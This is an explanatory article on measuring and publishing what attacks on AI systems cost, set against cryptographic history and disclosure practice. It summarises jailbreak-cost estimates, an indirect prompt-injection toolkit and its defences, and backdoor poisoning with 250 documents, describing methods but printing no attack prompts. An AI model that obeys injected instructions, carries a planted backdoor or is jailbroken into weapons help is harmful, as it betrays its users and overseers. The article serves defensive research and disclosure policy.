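# Publishing attack-cost studies in AI security: how to report what an attack costs alongside detection and mitigation results

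## What an attack-cost study measures

An attack-cost study measures the resources an attacker needs to make an AI system fail or give help that its developer meant it to withhold. These may be measured in dollars, computing, queries to the system or hours of work. Most such studies concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and agents, which are language models that use software to do things like send emails, place orders and run commands. Researchers do this work to find weak systems before criminals do, and must then decide what to publish. Reporting that an attack takes few resources may persuade a company to fix its product, but it may also give attackers a place to start.

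An attack cost is the money, computing, queries or labour that an attacker spends for one successful attack, under stated conditions. It includes failed attempts, so if an attacker succeeds once in ten tries, the cost covers all ten. The conditions matter because a system that a skilled team can break in about an hour may take a beginner weeks.

### The parts of a cost

Preparation is a one-time cost that includes writing or downloading software, renting a machine, and searching for an approach that works. Each attempt then has its own cost, usually a charge for queries to a model. Both preparation and attempts also take labour, which researchers tend to leave out because they aren't billed for it.

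*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the difference with estimates of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. The study counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, which included biological weapons and cyberattacks. The team randomly combined techniques from a ready-made kit of 67 and estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as both models stood in mid-July 2026. These are preparation costs. An attacker who has a universal jailbreak can presumably use it on the next request for little more than the price of an ordinary query, until the developer blocks it.

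Both prices, $58 and $278, are for random search. When specialists chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 out of 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 out of 500 worked, compared with 18 out of 1,000. Expertise can replace much of the computing, so neither price applies to an attacker who has that expertise, or to one who must first build the kit. The team found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by either route, so it could give only a lower bound on the cost, inferred statistically from failed attempts.

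### Success, effort and detection

Studies of jailbreaks usually lead with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Two attacks can have the same success rate but very different costs. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) tested three jailbreak methods on small models, using 100 harmful requests from a public test set and another language model to judge success. Against the model Zephyr-7b, the method PAIR, which revises its request based on the model's answers for up to 20 rounds, succeeded on 60% of the requests. A method that rewords the request only once succeeded on 61%.

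Every extra round adds to an attack's cost and, as Menon and Cheng point out, gives the system's operator another chance to notice. They propose a second score, reported alongside the success rate, that deducts up to a fifth from each success depending on how much of its allowance the attack used. PAIR drops to 48% on this score, while the single rewording stays the same. The correction is sensible but rough. They chose the maximum penalty of a fifth themselves. PAIR's scores on all three models are also exactly four-fifths of its success rates, so every success must have received the full penalty, and the new score cannot distinguish PAIR's successes that took few queries from those that took many. Menon and Cheng also did not test a detector, so the link between extra queries and getting caught remains a plausible assumption.

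*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. The total includes operations run by the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the judge. Against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model, an attack that picks from stock templates needed an average of about 23 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. A method that computes its wording from the model's internals needed about 400 trillion. Counting operations lets readers compare attacks that ran on different machines at different prices, but it leaves out the work of the person who wrote the templates.

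Attackers can compute directly on a model's internals only if they have its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Qwen2.5-7B. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or patch every copy, so a flaw lasts as long as someone keeps the old file.

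A defence's detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. A mitigation is any change that prevents an attack, makes it more expensive or limits its harm. It doesn't have to detect anything. For example, a daily cap on an agent's payments limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

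### Work factor and cost to break

Engineers were comparing the cost of a break-in with the attacker's resources long before language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on controlling who may use the information in a shared computer, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles. They then added two from analysts of physical security, which they thought applied "only imperfectly" to computers.

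"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the work factor as the cost of getting round a protection, which the designer compares with the resources of a likely attacker. Its example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. A person typing each guess at a terminal will probably give up, but a computer trying a million a second finishes in under half a second. Whether the password is adequate depends on who is attacking, so an attack cost needs to be reported with its conditions.

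Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about work factors still holds. A designer can calculate a work factor when the attacker's best plan is to try every possibility. Many computer protections can't be defeated that way, so an intruder waits for a hardware fault or looks for a programmer's mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder saw no reliable way to estimate how long either would take. Teams of testers had already broken into many systems by finding such mistakes, but Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts that engineers did not yet have enough experience to turn those successes into estimates.

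The other borrowed principle was compromise recording: where a designer cannot prevent a break-in, a reliable sign that it happened may do instead. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can reach the plan inside only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner knows the plan has been exposed and draws up a new one. They doubted this principle too, because a break-in to a computer seldom leaves physical damage and a clever intruder can erase other traces. Still, the two principles together are a reasonable specification for an attack study, which should report what the break-in costs and whether the victim would know about it. Ehghaghi and colleagues revive the work factor by name, but their metrics don't cover whether an attack leaves evidence.

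In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed using a market to measure what it costs to find vulnerabilities. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Suppose a firm offers $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product and somebody sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same attack for the same money, so the cost to break the rival's product is at most $5,000. The firm can also offer a reward for every flaw found in its own product, repair each one, and wait until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward. The security company RSA had done something similar, offering prizes of up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system.

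A market price is useful because it includes labour, since whoever sells the flaw charges for the time it took to find. Schechter's upper bound is more reliable than the lower bound because it is based on an actual sale. The lower bound is inferred from nobody having claimed the reward, which assumes that everyone able to break the product has heard of the reward and would rather claim it than use the flaw.

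Schechter also noted in a footnote that an attacker may be able to spread the cost of an attack over repeated uses. A lock that costs $1,000 to break will protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, but only if the thief cannot spread the $1,000 over ten or more thefts. Software makes such reuse easy. The preparation cost per use of a universal jailbreak approaches zero as the number of uses grows.

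### What MetaPI's dollars count

Even a precise figure can need a lot of interpretation. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places malicious instructions in something an agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email or a product listing. The team's toolkit, MetaPI, turns existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that measure how useful agents are) into security tests. A language model looks for places where an outsider could plausibly plant text, sets a harmful goal, and then tests the text against the agent and revises it over at most 12 rounds. The team began with 150 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover a personal assistant's apps, customer service and command-line work, and ended with 183 attacks on 107 of the tasks.

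Generating the attacks cost about $65, or $0.32 to $0.39 per attack depending on the benchmark. Testing the defences against them cost about $87 more, so the main results cost roughly $152 in total.

The 32 to 39 cents is the cost of producing one attack, whether or not it works. In the main comparison, 83 of 178 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. Dividing the $65 by those 83 gives about 80 cents per success, which is more than double the published figure and closer to an attack cost in the strict sense. For most of the attacks, "success" meant that the agent requested the harmful action with the right details, even if the action did not go through.

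The bill covers only the fees that commercial services charge for running language models. It leaves out the workstation that ran the rest of the pipeline, the graphics cards on which the team ran two of the defences, the labour of designing the toolkit and selecting 30 of one benchmark's 50 tasks by hand, and the work other people did to build the benchmarks. Each result comes from a single run. The choice of model also matters. The team mostly used an inexpensive one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as both attacker and victim. In one set of tests, the success rate was at least 50% with DeepSeek's model as the attacker but only 29% with a GPT model, because the GPT model often refused to write the malicious text.

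Other conditions push the price down. MetaPI's attacking model was given the user's task and a full record of the agent doing it normally, and it could test its attacks in the same environment. A stranger who writes to somebody else's assistant has none of these advantages. Wang and colleagues included them deliberately because the benchmark tests whether defences hold against a well-informed opponent, so the 35-cent figure doesn't estimate what a real fraudster would pay.

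The $87 also paid for tests of defences. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data and tells the agent not to obey it, cut the attack success rate from 50% to 25% on the personal-assistant tasks with little loss of usefulness. On the command-line tasks it cut the rate only from 44% to 38%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which has the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, but the agent's score for ordinary work on the assistant tasks fell from 82.5% to 33.7%, and Wang and colleagues caution that many of the runs never reached the planted text. MELON, a detector that halts the agent when it raises an alarm, reduced the success rate to 35% on the assistant tasks, while the score for ordinary work fell to 65%. That score comes from runs without any attack, so false alarms probably explain part of the loss. It is unclear how much, because the study's headline measures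 are success rate, usefulness and computing used, and do not include a false-positive rate.

### Figure, method and tools

If the 35-cent figure is accurate, a security manager can use it in a budget meeting as evidence that attacks will come in bulk, and a fraudster can use it as a reason to start attacking. The figure is dual use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, treats the balance between the two as varying by field. The balance depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge without the researchers' help.

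It also depends on what the researchers publish. They can publish the figure, which is the cost and the conditions under which it holds, the method, explained so that a competent reader could follow it, or working tools, which are the code and the finished attack texts. A figure saves an attacker the expense of finding out whether a route is worth trying. A method saves the research, and tools save most of the labour as well. Publishing tools therefore changes how to interpret what MetaPI's cost figure leaves out. The weeks or months spent building the toolkit are a real cost to the people who built it, but close to none for anyone who downloads it.

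Published studies do not fit neatly into one of the three. Wang and colleagues report the figure, explain the method at length with excerpts from their prompts, and plan to release the code. They acknowledge that attack tooling is dual-use, but say that every attack ran in a test environment on synthetic data and is tailored to a particular benchmark task. Their case studies describe the successful attack texts without quoting them. Timm and colleagues published their prices, a taxonomy of techniques and two abridged transcripts, and gave the unredacted transcripts only to the companies whose models had failed.

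There are five positions on how much to publish. Advocates of full disclosure would publish the cost figure, the method and the tools without waiting for a fix. Advocates of coordinated disclosure would first tell those who can repair the flaw, then publish after an agreed delay. A third group would publish the cost, so that buyers and regulators can act on it, but withhold the method. A more cautious group would share the most dangerous findings only with vetted readers. A fifth group would publish an attack's cost only in a paired report, which also gives detection and mitigation results for the same attack.

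## The case for publishing everything

Advocates of full disclosure argue that attackers probably know about the flaw already. A professional attacker can spend months on a single target and needs only one way in, while a defender has many systems to protect and little time for any of them. If researchers publish only a warning, the defender must rebuild the attack before testing a fix. Secrecy therefore hinders defenders more than it hinders determined attackers, who will find the method anyway.

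Two other arguments for publishing don't depend on what attackers know. First, customers who never hear about a flaw keep trusting the product and buying more of it. Second, outsiders can check only what researchers publish. For example, readers can turn MetaPI's cost per attack into a cost per success only because Wang and colleagues published both what the attacks cost and how many succeeded.

### Locks and ciphers

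Locksmiths had this dispute in the nineteenth century. In 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked a lock that the Bramah company had displayed for decades with a reward of 200 guineas for opening it. He needed about 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Some people objected that discussing such feats in public taught burglars to pick locks. Hobbs's defence, which appears in a treatise on locks that Charles Tomlinson edited in 1853, was that burglars already knew more about picking locks than any book could teach them, while the honest people who bought the locks did not. The treatise compares the objection to an earlier one against revealing how dairymen adulterated London's milk, which only informed their customers because the dairymen already knew.

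Hobbs sold locks for a rival firm, so he had a commercial reason to embarrass Bramah. His argument also rests on the factual claim that criminals already know about the weaknesses, and he had no figures to support it. Researchers have since collected data on attacks that follow the disclosure of software flaws.

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Only the key should be secret, because a key is short and its users can change it quickly if they lose it. An army cannot replace its whole cipher system every time the enemy captures a manual. Saltzer and Schroeder made the idea one of their eight design principles, under the name "open design".

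Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a system which fails once people understand it was already weak. AI researchers apply much the same test when they use an adaptive attack, one revised by someone who knows which defence is in place. A filter that works only while its rules are secret will fail that test. Kerckhoffs was writing about designs, though, and his principle doesn't imply that publishing an attack is harmless.

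### The DES machine

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) as its cipher for unclassified data in 1977. A DES key is 56 bits long, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. By the late 1990s many cryptographers thought this was too few, but US officials maintained that breaking a single message would take months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars.

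The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to measure the cost. The machine, an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, took less than a year and less than $250,000 to build. In July 1998 it won one of RSA's prize challenges by finding the key to a test message in 56 hours, testing about 88 billion keys a second. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet, was 39 days.

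EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, because at that speed the machine could try only about a quarter of the keys in that time, and the average search would take between four and five days. Almost all of the $250,000 is a preparation cost, since the same machine can attack the next message for little more than the cost of electricity. According to the designers' account on the website of the chip company Rambus, most of the money went on one-time research and design.

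EFF then published *Cracking DES*, a book with the complete design of the chips, circuit boards and software, so that other researchers could reproduce the machine and improve on it. The book came out only on paper because US export controls might have made it a crime to publish the same material online. Volunteers later scanned it, and the scans are available, according to the project page. John Gilmore, who led the project, argued in material from the book's publisher, O'Reilly, that if a civil-liberties group could afford such a machine, practically anyone could.

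When EFF announced the result, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said experts had known for years that someone could build a DES cracker, and that the news was how cheaply it could be done. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, noted that a single machine can run unnoticed, while a collaboration of thousands of computers across the internet can't be hidden and so is useless for reading real secrets.

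The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's encryption standards, responded six months later. In a notice in the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, it cited the $250,000 and the 56 hours and said it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications". It proposed Triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys. In November 1999, NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) made Triple DES the preferred cipher and allowed single DES only in older systems, effective March 2000. A new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, followed in November 2001. NIST (2004) later proposed withdrawing the old standard, but withdrew it only in May 2005, almost seven years after EFF found the key.

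The published price probably changed NIST's position on DES. When an earlier search first found a DES key, NIST told federal agencies that the cipher, properly used, was still adequate for many applications. It dropped that assurance after EFF's result. But NIST had already begun work on a replacement in January 1997, and its five-yearly review of DES was due in December 1998 anyway.

It is less clear that publishing the design made a difference. NIST cited the price and the running time. RSA had set the test message and could confirm the answer, so EFF had proved that its machine worked before anyone read the published design. An advocate of full disclosure can reply that the design let sceptics check the price, which mattered because officials had been denying that such a machine was affordable. Still, the case supports publishing an attack's cost more clearly than it supports publishing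 the method. Researchers can publish the cost without the method, as Google did when it released an attack estimate but withheld the quantum circuits behind it.

### The price of a forged signature

The second case concerns SHA-1, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint rather than the file. If an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Cryptographers announced a theoretical attack of this kind in 2005, but nobody carried one out until 2017.

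In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, estimated that producing any two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint would cost about $11,000. The more dangerous version, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins, would cost about $45,000. Readers can easily check this second estimate, because the paper reports that the job would take one mid-range graphics card 107 years and that such cards rented for $35 a month. Leurent and Peyrin also carried out the second attack, using 900 cards for two months. They paid $75,000 because rental prices were higher at the time and they lost some time tuning the attack. Neither the $45,000 nor the $75,000 includes their labour, although they describe the attack as extremely technical and say it needed a lot of engineering.

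Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures "now offer virtually no security in practice". Within days, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann objected in a mailing-list post, *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks* (2020), that this should apply only where the attacker has two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery. He was asking for the conditions that should accompany any attack cost. A forged signature might be worth $45,000 to a criminal if it were on a large payment, but not if it were on an ordinary email.

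NIST had already urged a rapid move to newer hash functions in 2006 and deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011. In December 2022, almost three years after the paper, it announced that it would end all remaining uses of SHA-1 to protect data by 31 December 2030. It cited Leurent and Peyrin's work as evidence that attacks were becoming more severe. NIST published a draft schedule in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024). In April 2026, it still listed the revised standard that will remove SHA-1 as a plan.

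If NIST meets its deadline, 25 years will have passed since the first announced attack. Leurent and Peyrin give three reasons for the slow start: producing a pair of matching files took more than a decade, such pairs are hard to use against real systems, and changing software is expensive. Advocates of publication can fairly cite the first reason, since it is harder to delay responding to a demonstrated attack with a stated cost than to a theoretical result.

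But this was not strictly full disclosure. Leurent and Peyrin warned the developers of GnuPG, a widely used program for signing and encrypting messages, and the developers changed its current version to reject the vulnerable signatures before the paper appeared. Leurent and Peyrin also withheld the code that generates the matching files, to give others time to install countermeasures.

### 250 poisoned documents

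A more recent example concerns poisoning attacks on language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, someone plants text there so that a future model will learn a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user's message contains a particular trigger phrase.

Researchers had usually measured the attacker's task as a percentage of the training text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute questioned that approach in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. Larger models also got more clean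 text, following a standard rule of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. The team ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was designed to be harmless, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured how much the trigger increased the unpredictability of the model's text, and counted an increase of more than 50 on its scale as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with the increase exceeding 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

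Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length for that model. In smaller experiments, the team found a similar pattern when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

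A count of documents is only part of an attack's cost, because it leaves out the work of getting them into a developer's training data. Souly and colleagues do not estimate the cost in money. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that a commercial model then goes through, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Nobody knows yet whether the same number of documents would suffice for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. They discuss filtering training data and searching finished models for backdoors but leave testing these defences to future work, so the study does not show how many of the documents a defender would catch.

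Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the result could encourage attackers. They argue that publishing should still help defenders more, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. They also argue that defenders shouldn't be caught unprepared by an attack they believed impossible. The basic attack was already in the literature, and they limited what they added to it by not demonstrating it from start to finish on a realistic product and not releasing their code or data.

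Anthropic adds that getting any chosen text into the training data was harder for attackers than supplying enough documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This is reassuring about publication, but it makes the finding less useful as a warning. If access is the main obstacle, a developer needs to know what access costs, and the study did not measure that.

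Hobbs's argument doesn't fit this case well. A burglar could learn to pick locks by practising on them, but finding out that 250 documents were enough took dozens of training runs on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Few criminals would have paid for that, but few defenders would have either, so without publication the companies that filter training data might have kept planning for the wrong quantity.

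### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

NIST could tell agencies to stop using DES because Triple DES was ready and did the same job, though withdrawal still took years. Language models have no comparable replacement. A company that learns of a cheap jailbreak can retrain its model or add a filter, but neither gives the kind of assurance that a longer key does, and the next jailbreak may be just as cheap. Downloaded copies of open-weight models may never be fixed.

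Kerckhoffs's principle also depends on a key that users can change. A chatbot's refusal to help with a dangerous request has no equivalent that its operator can change. Some defences for agents come closer to meeting the principle. CaMeL, for example, doesn't depend on secrecy, though it made the agent much less useful.

Published attacks also differ in what a reader needs before using them. EFF spent most of its budget on research and design, so its book saved a second builder much of the expense. That builder still had to have custom chips made, assemble thousands of parts and intercept an encrypted message, whereas someone who reads a working jailbreak may only have to copy it.

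In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that short phrases could make one family of models lose track of text they had already read. The simpler version of the attack requires no access to the model's internals and no more skill than an average chatbot user has. In one set of tests, the average score of a small model fell by 62%. Le Mercier and colleagues released all their code and data, and reported patterns inside the model that might help someone build a defence. Full publication helps other researchers test such a defence, but in this case it leaves an attacker with almost nothing to work out.

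### Published techniques as training data

Until recently, most published attacks still took some skill to use. Patrick Fussell, who leads the IBM team that imitates attackers to test clients' defences, thinks language models are removing this protection. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he recalls that a beginner who read about a new technique used to have to set up a lab, make mistakes and fix them, which gave defenders time to respond. Now developers train models on the blog posts, conference talks and code that describe these techniques, and a patient beginner can ask a model to combine the information.

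Fussell describes how the security community used to learn from publication. One person explained a technique, another built a tool, and a third worked out how to detect it. He thought the benefits of sharing among professionals usually outweighed the harm, but he doubts that this will last. He expects the newest work to move into private groups whose members trust one another to keep it out of the next model's training data.

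He gives no measurements of how much published techniques improve models' ability to help a beginner, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It probably depends on what researchers publish. A model can learn a lot from working code and a full explanation, but very little from the statement that an attack cost $250,000.

Advocates of publication can answer that defenders use language models too. A security team that reads about a new technique can ask a model to help write a detection rule or check its own systems for the weakness, and a small team with no specialist gains the most from that help. If the technique is shared only within a private group, the small team doesn't learn of it and can't ask a model for help, while a capable attacker may find it independently. Fussell himself expects that newcomers will find the field harder to enter and that companies that build detection from public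 research will need private partnerships instead. He sees a benefit in valuable techniques staying effective for longer. This benefits testers like his team, but a technique stays effective only against organisations that haven't learned to stop it.

This answer depends on how quickly defenders can act. A detection rule may be ready the same afternoon, but a hospital or a bank still has to test it before deploying it, and an attacker has no such step. If a flaw has no available fix, a model that helps both sides understand it helps the attacker more, because the defender can't yet use that understanding to repair the flaw.

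## The case for fixing the flaw before publishing

Coordinated disclosure delays publication for an agreed period so that defenders can repair the flaw first. If they do, attackers who read the publication learn about an attack that no longer works. Supporters of this position agree with advocates of full disclosure that customers should hear about flaws and that outsiders should be able to check results, but the two groups disagree about when this should happen.

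The researcher first reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it. The company then triages the report, confirming that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is, before it writes a fix, tests it and delivers it to users. The embargo, the agreed delay between the private report and publication, has to be long enough for all of this. When the embargo ends, the company usually issues an advisory telling customers what to install, and the researcher publishes the details.

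ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, describes how a company should receive reports and issue advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how to triage and fix the flaws. Neither sets a deadline in days. If a flaw affects several companies, or a company doesn't reply, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists.

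### Why researchers set deadlines

For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let each vendor choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in software from Google and other companies. The team now gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though it may allow 14 more days if the vendor commits to finishing by then. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

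Without a deadline, a vendor loses very little by delaying a fix. Its customers don't know about the flaw, and engineers repairing it aren't building anything the company can sell. A deadline makes the delay public and limits how long users stay exposed to attackers who have found the same flaw independently. Project Zero can't measure how often attackers do this, but believes it is common enough to justify some urgency.

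Project Zero added a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline in February 2015. From then until July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws reported under a deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a fix. Vendors can therefore usually meet a deadline, though the figures don't measure how much longer they would have taken without one. Google has rarely made exceptions, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in processor design.

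Google Project Zero's 90-day limit was still in force in autumn 2026. A flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October has a deadline of 28 January 2027. In early November, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The page also shows that repair times vary widely. FreeType's developers fixed a flaw in their font program on the day they heard about it, while Imagination took 101 days to fix one in its graphics technology.

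That page is part of a trial that began in July 2025. Project Zero now names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, explained that a fix often has to pass from the maker of a component to the maker of a device before it reaches anyone's phone. With early notice, the device maker knows to expect a fix. Project Zero considers the notice safe because all complex software has flaws, so attackers learn almost nothing from hearing that one more exists. They would learn more from an attack cost announced during the embargo.

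A deadline also works only if the researcher is willing to publish when it passes. Project Zero can do this because its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and building the rest takes considerable skill and time. With a jailbreak, an attacker may only need to copy the prompt. A researcher who has made a model explain how to build a chemical weapon can't responsibly publish the prompt on day 90 just because the company was slow. They can still publish that the jailbreak exists, what it cost to find and how long the company has known about it. This puts some pressure on the company, but less than full technical details would.

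### Two early AI cases

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of tampering with the data that developers use to train image models. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes from a list that is years old. By then, some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. The team calculated that an attacker who spent about $60 on domain names could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The estimate excludes labour. The team relied on earlier experiments for the claim that such a small share could affect a model.

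The team notified the maintainers of all ten datasets it had found vulnerable and suggested an inexpensive defence. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image along with its address, so that the download program can reject any image that has changed. Some maintainers added fingerprints, and a widely used download program gained an option to check them. However, the check also rejects harmless images that a website has merely resized, and it can't help anyone who already has an altered copy.

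LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023 for a different reason, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in them. It released a cleaned version of its largest list the following August, but it could not withdraw the lists that people had already downloaded. The price has also become harder to interpret, because the later finding about 250 poisoned documents suggests that, at least for text, a price per document would be more useful than a price per percentage of a dataset.

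In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with less than $20 of queries that any paying customer could send. They estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost less than $2,000. The attack does not reveal the rest of the model.

This was close to textbook coordinated disclosure. The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting the parameters, checked the results with the company, and then deleted them. It warned every service it knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variation of the attack worked on them. Before the paper came out, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. At OpenAI's request, the team also left the width of gpt-3.5-turbo's internal layers out of the paper.

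The number stayed unpublished for only a few days. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), working independently, estimated the width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published that same month. Project Zero worries about this kind of coincidence. Both teams here were academic or industrial researchers who intended to publish, but nobody knows whether someone with other intentions had also found the width.

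The case also shows that a cost figure can go out of date during an embargo. OpenAI had retired Ada and Babbage in January 2024, two months before the paper appeared, and had since changed how its service answered the relevant queries. The $20 figure was accurate, but no one could carry out that attack any longer. The figure is still useful as history and as a warning to other companies whose services work in a similar way. An OpenAI customer, however, would want to know what the attack cost after the change. Researchers who wait for a fix can measure the cost again before publishing to show how much protection the fix added.

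### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Researchers who find jailbreaks often can't find anyone at the company who wants to hear from them, as both of those teams could. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) surveys the leading developers' reporting channels as of August 2026. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS and has reported several jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

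They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, which cover conventional security problems such as access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user mark a single answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it.

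OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. Someone who measured the cost of a jailbreak inside such a programme would need the company's consent to publish the figure, however old it was.

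Under coordinated disclosure, researchers accept an embargo because publication follows. An agreement with no end date removes the pressure of a deadline, since the company can take as long as it likes and outsiders will never know. Researchers who find this unacceptable can stay out of the programme, but then they have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many post their findings on social media instead.

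Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that developers have a reason to insist on secrecy, since publishing a working weapons jailbreak before the flaw is fixed could have very serious results. They would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential permanently, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately. An attack cost would presumably count as a general description.

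The developer also decides how serious each report is. Under the programme's terms, Anthropic pays rewards at its own discretion, according to an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company which advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to underrate a successful jailbreak. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a severe finding brings them more money and attention. Both incentives are good reasons to publish the rubric and to allow appeals to someone who works for neither side.

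Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers also stay quiet because they fear lawsuits, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help prove negligence. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer messages.

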